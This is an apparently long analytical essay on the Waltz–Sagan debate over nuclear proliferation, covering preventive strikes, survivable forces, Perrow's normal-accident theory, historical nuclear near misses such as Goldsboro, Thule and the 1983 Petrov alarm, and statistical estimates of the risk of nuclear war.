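Waltz divided the danger of preventive war into two periods. While a rival is still building its first bomb, a strike may look attractive because the attacker need not fear nuclear retaliation. Waltz still thought it unlikely. Unless the strike was devastating, the victim could start again, and the attacker would have to strike again or occupy the country, either of which would be "forbiddingly difficult". Once the rival had even a rudimentary arsenal, Waltz thought the possibility of retaliation would rule out an attack.

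Sagan expects military officers to favour preventive war more than civilians do, even against a rival that already has some nuclear weapons. Officers are more likely to think that war is inevitable, so they would rather fight before the enemy grows stronger. They prefer to attack because it lets them follow their own plans and forces the enemy to react. They also tend to leave the problem of governing a ruined country to the politicians.

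The American record fits this argument well. In April 1950 a National Security Council paper ruled out a preventive attack on the Soviet Union because it would not force a surrender, many Americans would find it repugnant, and it would damage relations with allies. Senior officers continued to favour the idea. Truman dismissed the commandant of the Air War College that September for advocating it to the press, and in 1953 the air force chief of staff, Nathan Twining, warned that waiting was "a suicidal path". Eisenhower had no moral objection, according to Sagan, but he doubted that war was inevitable and asked a group of officers what they would do with such a victory. Some civilians also wanted a preventive war, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and Sagan does not claim that the United States came close to starting one.

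In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Sagan (2001) argues that India's army chief, Krishnaswami Sundarji, hoped the Brasstacks exercise of 1986–87 would provoke a Pakistani response that would give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme. India held the exercise in Rajasthan, which borders Pakistan, with some 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. The usual account of the resulting crisis is that Pakistan mistook the exercise for preparations to attack. Sagan's evidence for his account includes the testimony of one of Sundarji's senior associates and the memoirs of P. N. Hoon, who commanded the Western Army and wrote that the prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, did not know of the plan.

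Gandhi himself considered attacking first at a meeting in January 1987. Sundarji told the group that India could protect its cities from retaliation, but when pressed he could not say how. A defence ministry adviser argued against the attack and prevailed. The recollections of fellow officers do not conclusively prove what Sundarji intended. If they are right, a general in a country with unusually strict civilian control of the military tried to bring about a war that his government had not chosen.

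Several states have attacked nuclear programmes. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 and a reactor that Syria was secretly building in September 2007. On 13 June 2025, a day after the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel began a twelve-day war against Iran, during which American bombers struck three nuclear sites. In late February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and preventing an Iranian bomb was one of their stated reasons.

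These attacks count against Waltz's view that strikes on unfinished programmes were unlikely, though they support his doubts about what such strikes could achieve. After 1981 Iraq began a larger, secret weapons programme, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The 2025 strikes on Iran did not settle the dispute over its nuclear programme for even a year. Syria, however, did not rebuild its reactor. Waltz's prediction about the second period has held so far, as nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear programme since its first test in 2006.

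Sagan was right that seeking the bomb would make a state a target, but elected civilians ordered these attacks. In 1981 Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, overruled objections to the raid from the heads of military intelligence and the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, although the military chief of staff supported it. Civilian control is therefore less of a safeguard against preventive strikes than Sagan's argument implies. The attackers also used conventional weapons against countries that had no nuclear weapons, so the strikes are weak evidence about the preventive *nuclear* war he feared.

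### Forces that can survive an attack

Waltz expected any nuclear state to protect enough of its weapons to retaliate, but Sagan predicted that military organisations left to themselves might not. Shelters and decoys take money that a service would rather spend on missiles or aircraft. New ways of basing weapons often require new units, which established units resist. Officers who expect to strike first may see little need for weapons that can survive an enemy's first strike. Routines can reveal the location of even well-hidden weapons, and commanders may not discover the mistake until someone attacks.

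In the mid-1950s the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) planned to respond to a crisis by sending its nuclear bombers to overseas bases near the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation pointed this out, but SAC changed its plans only after they appealed to its officers' superiors. The US Navy's leaders did not want to pay for ballistic-missile submarines, and many submariners thought submarines were for sinking ships. Missile submarines later became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal.

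The Soviet navy revealed the movements of its missile submarines. It sent unencrypted messages through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. An American submarine crew found and tapped the cable. The US Navy then knew when and where Soviet submarines would patrol in the Pacific, and kept an attack submarine trailing each one.

Sagan's clearest example of a strong force defeated because of its routines is the Egyptian air force in June 1967. It had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, and President Nasser said publicly that Israel's fear of them was a deterrent to war. During the crisis the Egyptians parked most of their aircraft wing-tip to wing-tip on the runways, which made them easier to launch but also easier to destroy. They expected any attack to come at dawn, so they kept fighters in the air and crews on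 alert until 7.30 each morning. The Israelis had watched this routine and attacked at 7.45, when the fighters had landed to refuel and the pilots were at breakfast. They virtually destroyed the force within hours.

Egypt had only conventional aircraft, and Waltz would answer as he did about China's missiles, that destroying virtually all of a nuclear force is not enough. That is a strong reply, but predictable routines could make an attacker sure, perhaps wrongly, that it would find every warhead.

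China's history gives some support to both Sagan and Waltz. China tested a bomb in 1964 but did not have a secure second-strike force until the early 1980s. The officers in charge of its missiles in the 1970s asked for more of them but did little on their own to make them harder to destroy. China succeeded in camouflaging its missiles and basing them in caves only after Mao Zedong approved a weapons institute's proposals in 1975. Waltz's argument suggests that China would have protected them sooner. But nobody attacked China in those years, which fits his view that even a small nuclear force deters attack. In 1969 the Soviet military prepared for a strike, and Sagan thinks the political leaders held back partly because the United States put its own nuclear forces on alert, which is help that a new nuclear state cannot count on.

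### Normal accidents

On the third requirement, that weapons not go off by accident or without authority, Sagan relies on a theory Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow starts from the fact that equipment, procedures and operators all fail at times. Safeguards usually contain these failures, but occasionally two or more small ones combine in a way that no designer foresaw.

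Whether this leads to disaster depends on how interactively complex and tightly coupled the system is. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily understand. Such complexity tends to be high when parts are close together, when one component serves several others, and when operators must infer what is happening from indirect signs. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly, with little slack in which to stop an error. When a system has both properties, operators have no time to work out what is going wrong. Perrow calls the resulting accident "normal" because it is to be expected sooner or later, even if it is rare.

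| | Simple, linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams | Nuclear power plants, aircraft, nuclear weapons, military early warning |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly lines | Universities |

Perrow's theory is about systems that can fail suddenly and in ways that are hard to understand. A dam has only the first problem, since engineers can understand why it failed. Universities are full of surprises, but they have time to adjust, for example by finding someone else to take a class when a lecturer falls ill.

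Four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced correct yet misleading readings. The operators followed their training and reduced the emergency flow of water to the reactor, which made things worse, and over half of the core melted. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

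Perrow also argued that a system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs both central control and local authority, which an organisation can hardly provide at once. Tight coupling calls for central control because there is no time for discussion, while complexity calls for giving authority to the people on the spot, who are best placed to make sense of an unfamiliar failure.

Perrow's idea of a "normal accident" does not imply that catastrophe is inevitable. He thinks that Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, came from avoidable mistakes and were not normal accidents. He adds that even a serious accident kills on a large scale only with further bad luck, such as the wrong wind and a crowded neighbourhood. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal if such conditions had been present.

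In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces and also considered organisational politics. A large arsenal has to be complex, and its designers couple it tightly so that it can retaliate quickly. Some of the people running it care most about safety, while others care more about readiness, their unit's budget or promotion.

### Why the usual remedies can fail

Organisations try to prevent accidents by adding back-ups, learning from their mistakes and building a strong safety culture. Sagan argues that each of these measures can fail and sometimes do harm.

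Back-ups work best when they fail independently. If two independent safeguards each fail once in every 100 times they are needed, both will fail together once in 10,000 times. But if a single cause also disables both once in 1,000 times, the pair will fail about eleven times in 10,000, and a third safeguard with the same weakness will hardly help. Back-ups also make a system harder to understand and can make people overconfident. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, managers believed that a second rubber seal would hold if the first failed in the cold.

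Safety checks can also fail because each person assumes that someone else will do them. In *On the Brink*, a review in The American Scholar of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, Sagan describes how this happened in 2007, when a crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana thinking that the missiles carried conventional warheads.

It is less certain how often this kind of harm outweighs the benefit. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a security system as it gained more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three explanations of how extra guards can backfire. Bunn's *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* accepts that the problems are real but points out that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit. Sagan acknowledges this. His argument is a reason to examine each added safeguard rather than to oppose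 safeguards in general.

The politics of blame makes it harder for organisations to learn from accidents. Senior people have a reason to blame a junior operator, because this protects them and costs less than redesigning the system. Operators know this, so they have a reason not to report mistakes. In 1980 a repairman dropped a wrench socket in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and it pierced the missile's fuel tank. When another airman, David Livingston, turned on a fan, a spark ignited the vapour and the missile exploded, killing him. The air force said nobody had ordered him to use the fan, but his surviving partner strongly disputed this.

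The same accident also shows that organisations can learn. Along with other incidents, it led the military to adopt solid-fuel missiles, less sensitive explosives and better devices to prevent a damaged warhead from detonating. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories had already spent years pressing for safer designs, often against air force opposition.

A strong culture can make people careful, but Sagan thinks it can also make them protective of their organisation's reputation and dismissive of critics. After the Damascus explosion, the secretary of the air force called the missile "a perfectly safe system to operate".

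### The bombers over Thule

Sagan's best-known example of a safeguard creating a new danger is at Thule in Greenland, where the United States had a radar station to detect Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) would not know whether its communications had broken down or an attack had begun. NORAD, the command responsible for warning of an attack, therefore installed sensors that would report a nuclear explosion. SAC wanted its own check, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to confirm that the base had not been destroyed. The Nuclear Information Project's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* explains that the bomber carried hydrogen bombs, which it did not need for watching the station, because it was part of a force that SAC kept in the air in case of a surprise attack.

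The extra check proved useful at least once, on 24 November 1961, when SAC lost contact with NORAD and all three missile-warning stations at the same moment. The supposedly independent lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, nuclear bomber crews across the United States had started their engines when a B-52 near Thule reported that there had been no attack.

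On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out on the bomber monitoring Thule, and the crew bailed out. The empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on the ice about seven and a half miles away. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that the conventional explosives in the plane's four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris, but did not cause a nuclear explosion.

If one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, the radio link to the base would probably have gone dead, the sensors would have reported a nuclear blast, and the bomber would have stopped answering. All three checks would have pointed to a Soviet attack, although one accident had caused them all to fail. Officers would have had little reason to suspect a crash, because the flight map the president had approved showed no bombers near Thule. Sagan writes that nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters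 had imagined this possibility.

Accounts differ on how likely a nuclear explosion was. According to Air Force Times' *The last flight of Hobo 28* (2017), Major D'Amario, one of the crew, knew as he parachuted down that the bombs would not "go nuclear" because they were one-point safe, meaning that if the explosive went off at a single point, it should not set off a nuclear explosion. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says that nobody could guarantee this at the time. The bombs behaved as their designers intended, but SAC had not weighed the risk at all and could have avoided it by sending an unarmed aircraft.

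SAC partly learned this lesson. It ordered the nuclear weapons off its airborne bombers the next day, and by December 1969 the aircraft watching Thule carried none. But Sagan found that SAC still planned to fly nuclear-armed bombers over the base in future crises.

### Why new nuclear states might have more accidents

Even if new nuclear states were as careful as the United States, each would add some risk of an accident. Sagan gives five reasons to expect them to do worse.

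Some new nuclear states will lack the money and skill to build safe weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found an Iraqi bomb design with so much uranium in its core that one inspector thought a rifle bullet might set it off. States that build weapons in secret also have few outsiders to check that the weapons are safe, and may be unable to run the full tests that help engineers design safer ones. South African engineers judged that their country's first device fell short of the safety standards they were developing.

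New nuclear rivals may also be close neighbours, which would leave them little time to find out whether a warning was false. The superpowers had hours to do this in the early Cold War and about half an hour in the 1960s. They had less than ten minutes only after missile submarines began to patrol near their coasts in the 1970s. India and Pakistan have had very little time from the start.

A leader who fears that the enemy will kill him first may let local commanders decide when to fire. During the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein told officers to launch chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed that Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. They might have inferred such an attack from a loss of communications. On 28 January 1991, American bombs hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that both the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether it was nuclear.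 Iraqi officers could have mistaken it for a nuclear attack.

Sagan's last reason is domestic unrest, which can lead to fighting near a storage site, sabotage or hasty attempts to move warheads. Waltz overlooked these dangers when he asked whom the factions in a civil war would aim nuclear weapons at. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a test missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China. He knew the risk but thought the weapons programme needed a public success to protect it from radicals.

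Short warning times are the most lasting of these problems because geography does not change, whereas weapon designs and operators' experience may improve with time. Sagan thought most of the dangers would remain dormant until new nuclear states deployed assembled weapons, and he called their good safety record "the lull before the storm". None of these states is known to have had an accidental nuclear explosion since, although India mistakenly fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan in 2022.

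The political scientist John Mueller has collected older forecasts that failed. In 1960 one commentator thought it was a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years, and in 1974 a scientist expected a deadly nuclear explosion every four or five years. Sagan's forecast is harder to test because he gave no date.

### Small arsenals and careful organisations

Perrow's theory supports Waltz's view that small nuclear forces are easier to control. A small arsenal has fewer parts that can interact. If its warheads are stored away from its missiles, it is also loosely coupled, because someone has to bring them together before they can be launched. Sagan agrees, and would like the United States and Russia to become more like new nuclear states in this respect.

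It is hard to keep an arsenal that way. A state that fears a first strike has reasons to spread its weapons out and keep some of them ready. A missile submarine on deterrent patrol has to carry its warheads, and India announced its first such patrol in 2018. The incentive to be careful, on which Waltz relied, did not stop the American air force from keeping hydrogen bombs in the air above Thule, though American leaders had every reason to avoid a false alarm there.

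Sagan is cautious about whether experienced nuclear states can help new ones. Sharing safety technology could reduce the risk of accidents, but it might also persuade a new nuclear state that it could safely keep a large force on high alert. He also thinks advice on civilian control of the military would work best in the countries that need it least.

The high-reliability school challenged Perrow more directly. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as American air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They credited technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, and letting the people closest to a problem decide what to do. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing. At least three people control the setting of the gear that catches the aircraft, and such back-ups do seem to help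 there.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes both schools. Perrow's chart puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. It puts most manufacturing among the safest, though some plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems complex and tightly coupled partly because he knew how often they failed.

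The high-reliability school chose to study organisations with good records, so it cannot show that their habits caused those records. The organisations also had advantages that others lack. Their technology changed slowly, and safety was a large part of their job. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, since controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to have time to correct a mistake. The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather.

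Letting the sailor stop a landing works because stopping is nearly always safe. Nuclear forces have no equally safe choice in a crisis, because launching on a false alarm would be a catastrophe, but holding back could mean losing the weapons to a real attack. The public wanted weapons that would always work when ordered and never go off otherwise. In the closing passage of *The Limits of Safety*, quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan concludes that the American military "performed with more success than we should have reasonably expected". That conclusion gives the high-reliability school some support.

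### What would separate the two schools

The lack of an accidental nuclear explosion cannot settle the dispute, because both schools expect such explosions to be rare. Near misses alone cannot settle it either because, as Leveson and colleagues observe, one can read Sagan's collection of them as evidence of either luck or strong defences.

In a fairer test, engineers would first rate the complexity and coupling of systems from their designs, without knowing their accident records. Researchers could then compare systems with similar hazards. If Perrow is right, the complex and tightly coupled ones should have more accidents from unforeseen combinations of failures, even under excellent management. If the high-reliability school is right, good management should remove most of the difference, even when the technology changes or the organisation is under pressure.

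Researchers could also compare how many accidents a new safeguard prevents with how many it causes, and check whether the same failures recur after an investigation. For each near miss, they could ask whether a safeguard designed for that kind of failure stopped it or someone stopped it by chance. This requires detailed incident records. Sagan could study American failures because the United States eventually released many of its files, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have published nothing comparable.

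## What do nuclear near misses show about the risk?

A near miss is an event that could have led to catastrophe if a safeguard, a person or luck had not stopped it. Some nuclear near misses are accidents with the weapons. Others are false warnings of an attack, or misjudgements in a crisis, when two hostile states are already looking for signs of war. These dangers grow at different rates as more states acquire nuclear weapons. Most known cases are American because American records are the most open, so the large number of American cases is not evidence that American forces are the most dangerous.

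### Weapons accidents

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Each had a yield of about four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), published by the National Security Archive, a research group, describes what Sandia's engineers found. The break-up pulled the safety pins out of one bomb. Its parachute opened, and its arming sequence ran much as it would in a deliberate drop. One switch, still in the "safe" position, prevented a nuclear explosion. The other bomb's parachute failed to open, so its high-voltage battery never started. The impact turned that bomb's switch to "armed" but also damaged the electrical contacts.

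A Sandia expert later concluded, in a memo quoted by the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013), that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. The switch worked as designed, but the same type had failed in other incidents, and a crash alone had turned the one in the second bomb.

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a supersonic cruise missile without a warhead during what it called routine maintenance. The missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, killing nobody. No safeguard stopped it in flight. Pakistan tracked it and did not fire back. India admitted the mistake two days later and eventually dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. The National Security Archive (2022) cites the case as an example of an accident that could start a wider conflict.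 The two countries were not in a crisis at the time. Had the launch happened in May 2025, when they were exchanging missiles, Pakistan would have had little reason to think it was a mistake.

The risk of weapons accidents depends mainly on how many weapons there are, how often they are moved, and whether they are assembled and ready for use. An American official warned in 1958 that accidents would become more likely as nuclear stockpiles grew in Western Europe. A tenth nuclear state with a small arsenal kept in storage would add little to this risk unless its weapons were much less safe than existing ones.

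### False warnings

The American warning system uses satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine and ground radars to track the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three stages of response. Officers first hold a missile display conference to evaluate a signal. If an attack seems possible, they call a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people. If the threat persists, they call a missile attack conference, which includes the president, though nobody had ever called one when the report was written.

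On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack because software simulating one had somehow passed from a test into the live displays. According to Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015), the pattern was what officers expected of an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. The alarm ended because the satellites and radars themselves showed no missiles. Engineers could not reproduce the exact failure, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

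At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. A faulty 46-cent chip had caused the false warning. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's own screens showed nothing wrong because none of them displayed the outgoing messages.

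Officers soon suspected an error, since the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit a plausible attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The call caused the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Defence Secretary Harold Brown admitted in a memo to President Carter, *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), that a program change meant to catch a repeat had not done so immediately.

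A false warning during the Cuban missile crisis left much less time to catch the mistake. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* gives the expected impact time as 9.02 a.m. An operator had run a test tape simulating a Cuban attack just as a satellite came into view. Sagan, in his book with Waltz, writes that officers discovered the mistake only when no explosion occurred. No safeguard had corrected the warning in time, though a single missile was weak evidence of a full Soviet attack.

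The best-known Soviet case occurred just after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system indicated one American missile launch and then four more, apparently because of sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and he did not fully trust the new system. Much of the detail comes from his later interviews. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors could still have waited for the ground radars, which detected nothing.

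On 25 January 1995, a Norwegian rocket launched to study the northern lights looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated his nuclear briefcase. Further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, know of no other false alarm in which an American or Russian leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response. They rank it one stage above the 1983 alarm. However, relations were fairly good in 1995, and a war was unlikely to begin with a single missile.

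The number of false warnings depends on how many states run warning systems, and the danger of a false warning depends on whether the state that receives it plans to fire before incoming missiles land. A new nuclear state without a warning system adds few false alarms of its own, but other states may misread its launches. A warning also becomes harder to interpret when several states could have fired the missile.

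### Misjudgements in a crisis

At the start of the Cuban missile crisis, the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base. At 4 a.m. on 26 October it launched the tenth over the Pacific, in a test it had scheduled before the crisis. Political leaders in Washington did not know about the launch and had given no further order for it. Nobody in charge had considered that Soviet intelligence might learn of the nine warheads and take the launch for an attack. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) points out that Moscow had no early-warning satellite in orbit. SAC's mistake was serious, but there is no evidence that it brought war close.

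Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana broke safety rules by rigging their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and on their own. For a time, the main barrier to an unauthorised launch was that nobody there wanted one. Someone altered the evidence before investigators could show it to higher authorities. An air force historian treats the same work as a success in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* (Hallsell, 2022). The commander of Strategic Air Command had told the unit to find a way to make the missiles ready although the manufacturer had not finished testing them, and the first went on alert on 27 October. The unit's colonel later boasted that "the weapon system had not yet been invented that professional Airmen could not outsmart."

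That same day a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Cuban gunners also fired on low-flying reconnaissance aircraft (National Security Archive, 2022). Kennedy chose not to retaliate at once. American ships were also dropping depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the usual account, three officers had to agree to fire it, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. The account relies heavily on the crew's memories, and historians disagree about how near the captain came to giving the order.

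Crises need two hostile sides, so the number of possible crises grows with the number of pairs of nuclear states. A tenth nuclear state would add nine pairs to the present 36, though perhaps only one or two of the new pairs would have anything to fight about. A new nuclear state with a bitter nuclear-armed neighbour could add a good deal to the risk of crises but very little to the risk of weapons accidents.

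### Did the safeguards work?

Hart and Goldwater thought the 1980 alarms showed that the system was sound, because people had recognised that the machines' information was false. In their view, the United States had in no sense come close to nuclear war. Sagan regards the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as normal accidents, and argues that they could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

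If layered safeguards explain the good record, most errors should be stopped early, and far fewer should reach each later stage. A different kind of check should catch any that get through, and a failure should not recur once engineers understand it. If disaster was often close, a single cause should sometimes defeat several safeguards at once, the outcome should often depend on timing or one person's judgement, and the same kinds of failure should keep recurring.

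The figures from January 1979 to June 1980 support the argument that safeguards work. American officers held 3,703 routine conferences, 147 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America, four threat assessment conferences, and no missile attack conferences. In both 1979 and 1980, raw sensor data showed that the reported attack was false. In response to the alarms, the air force gave NORAD a separate site for testing software, changed the format of the message that had carried the false numbers, and told SAC's duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensor data before alerting the bombers.

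Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with faults in the warning system's computers. Simulated attacks had also confused NORAD in 1962, 17 years before the larger alarm of 1979. At Goldsboro, the break-up of one aircraft defeated several safety devices at once, so the devices were not independent barriers.

Evidence also suggests that the false attack warning of June 1980 reached the White House even though the command posts doubted it. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke at three in the morning to a call about 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball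 (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The hour of the calls fits the June date, and the missile numbers resemble those on SAC's display, which went from 2 to 200 and then 2,020. But Gates blames an exercise tape, which caused the 1979 alarm, so his account may combine the two.

The view that layered safeguards keep false warnings from starting a war is the better supported one in peacetime, but it has much less support in a crisis, because some of the layers disappear. Barrett and colleagues report that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two of the three could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough. Thousands of harmless alarms in quiet years are therefore weak evidence of how officers would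 handle one during a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962.

### What 77 years without nuclear use can show

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the roughly 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear state in 1949. If the annual chance of nuclear use were a constant *p*, the probability of 77 years without it would be (1 − *p*)⁷⁷, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3.8 per cent. So the record is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any constant annual risk from zero to about 3.8 per cent.

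That limit is not an estimate of the risk. With an annual risk of 1 per cent, there would be a 46 per cent chance of 77 quiet years, and with a risk of 0.1 per cent the chance would be 93 per cent. The quiet years are therefore only about twice as likely under the lower figure, although it is ten times smaller. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* begins the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955, by which time both superpowers had large arsenals. Starting there raises the limit slightly, to 4.1 per cent.

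The same record gives a different limit if each nuclear state adds its own risk. The record covers about 525 state-years since 1949, counting Israel from 1967, India from 1974, Pakistan from 1998 and South Africa for the ten years to 1989. If each pair of nuclear states adds its own risk instead, the record covers about 1,704 pair-years.

| What has a constant risk | Exposure since 1949 | Upper limit for each, per year | Upper limit for nine states, per year | Upper limit for ten states, per year |
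|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world | 77 years | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Each nuclear state | 525 state-years | 0.57% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Each pair of nuclear states | 1,704 pair-years | 0.18% | 6.1% | 7.6% |

Counting state-years gives a small limit for one state, but it raises the limit for today's world, which has nine nuclear states compared with an average of fewer than seven since 1949. The increase in the limit from nine states to ten comes entirely from assuming that each state or pair carries a fixed risk. Waltz would reject that assumption because he expected deterrence to make states more careful as others armed, and we cannot tell from zero events which view is right.

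The record is even weaker evidence that weapons are safe from accidental nuclear explosions. The world's arsenals have accumulated roughly two million warhead-years without one. At 95 per cent confidence, that is consistent with a risk of up to about 1.5 per cent a year in an arsenal of 10,000 weapons. A review in the late 1960s set a limit of one in a million a year for an American arsenal of at least that size, which is about 15,000 times stricter. Engineers can support a claim that weapons meet that limit only by testing components and understanding how they fail.

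### Estimates of inadvertent nuclear war

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the steps that lead from a false alarm to an inadvertent nuclear war. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would produce a disaster, and ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain steps.

One estimate of the risk from false alarms uses American rates from 1977 to 1983, when there were between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year and either none or two threat assessment conferences. It assumes that Russian systems behaved like American ones and that the rates have changed little since. It also assumes that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would most likely happen once in 50 years and last between 13 and 30 days. In calm periods, the estimate requires both satellites and radars to indicate an attack, but during a crisis one of them could be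 enough.

The median estimate of the risk of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia was 0.9 per cent a year, with a mean of about 2 per cent and a 90 per cent interval of 0.02 to 7 per cent. The median fell to 0.3 per cent under the assumption that leaders would never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis. The absence of such a war over the 37 years the model covered would rule out only an annual risk above about 8 per cent, so it is a weak check on these results.

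The answer depends largely on how the model treats events that have never happened, such as a leader's decision to launch on a false warning. Its formula starts by treating every probability of a launch from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then lowers the average with each case in which a leader didn't launch. After one such case, the average probability that a leader would launch next time is one in three. Many people would think that far too high for a leader facing a single unexplained rocket in peacetime.

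Under the formula, halving the assumed rate of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk, because each alarm that ended harmlessly also counts as evidence that officers can recognise a false one. The formula therefore reflects both interpretations of near misses. An alarm shows that the system can fail, but its harmless ending is evidence that people can catch the failure. How much weight each gets depends on what one believed beforehand.

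Barrett and colleagues put more weight on comparisons between scenarios than on particular values. In the model, if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent, because leaders would have more time to discover a mistake. Keeping both countries' forces off high alert half the time would roughly halve the risk. These comparisons also depend on the model, but they do not require knowing the total risk precisely.

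Hellman separately estimated that deterrence between the United States and Russia has about a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, from all causes. This is close to the median of 0.9 per cent, but the two figures support each other less than they seem to, because the median covers only inadvertent war and comes from a model that used Hellman's estimate of how often crises occur. *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018) covers more ways a war could start but does not give a probability. RAND, the American research organisation, reports that the United States does not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

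### Secrecy, hindsight and survival

Secrecy makes any count of near misses incomplete. NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. A six-second alarm on 28 May 1980, a week before the better-known ones, became public only decades later. Brown told Carter that the government should be honest internally but make its repairs with "a minimum of publicity". Secrecy can also make the danger look worse, because dramatic incidents are more likely to leak than the thousands of routine alarms that officers handled without trouble.

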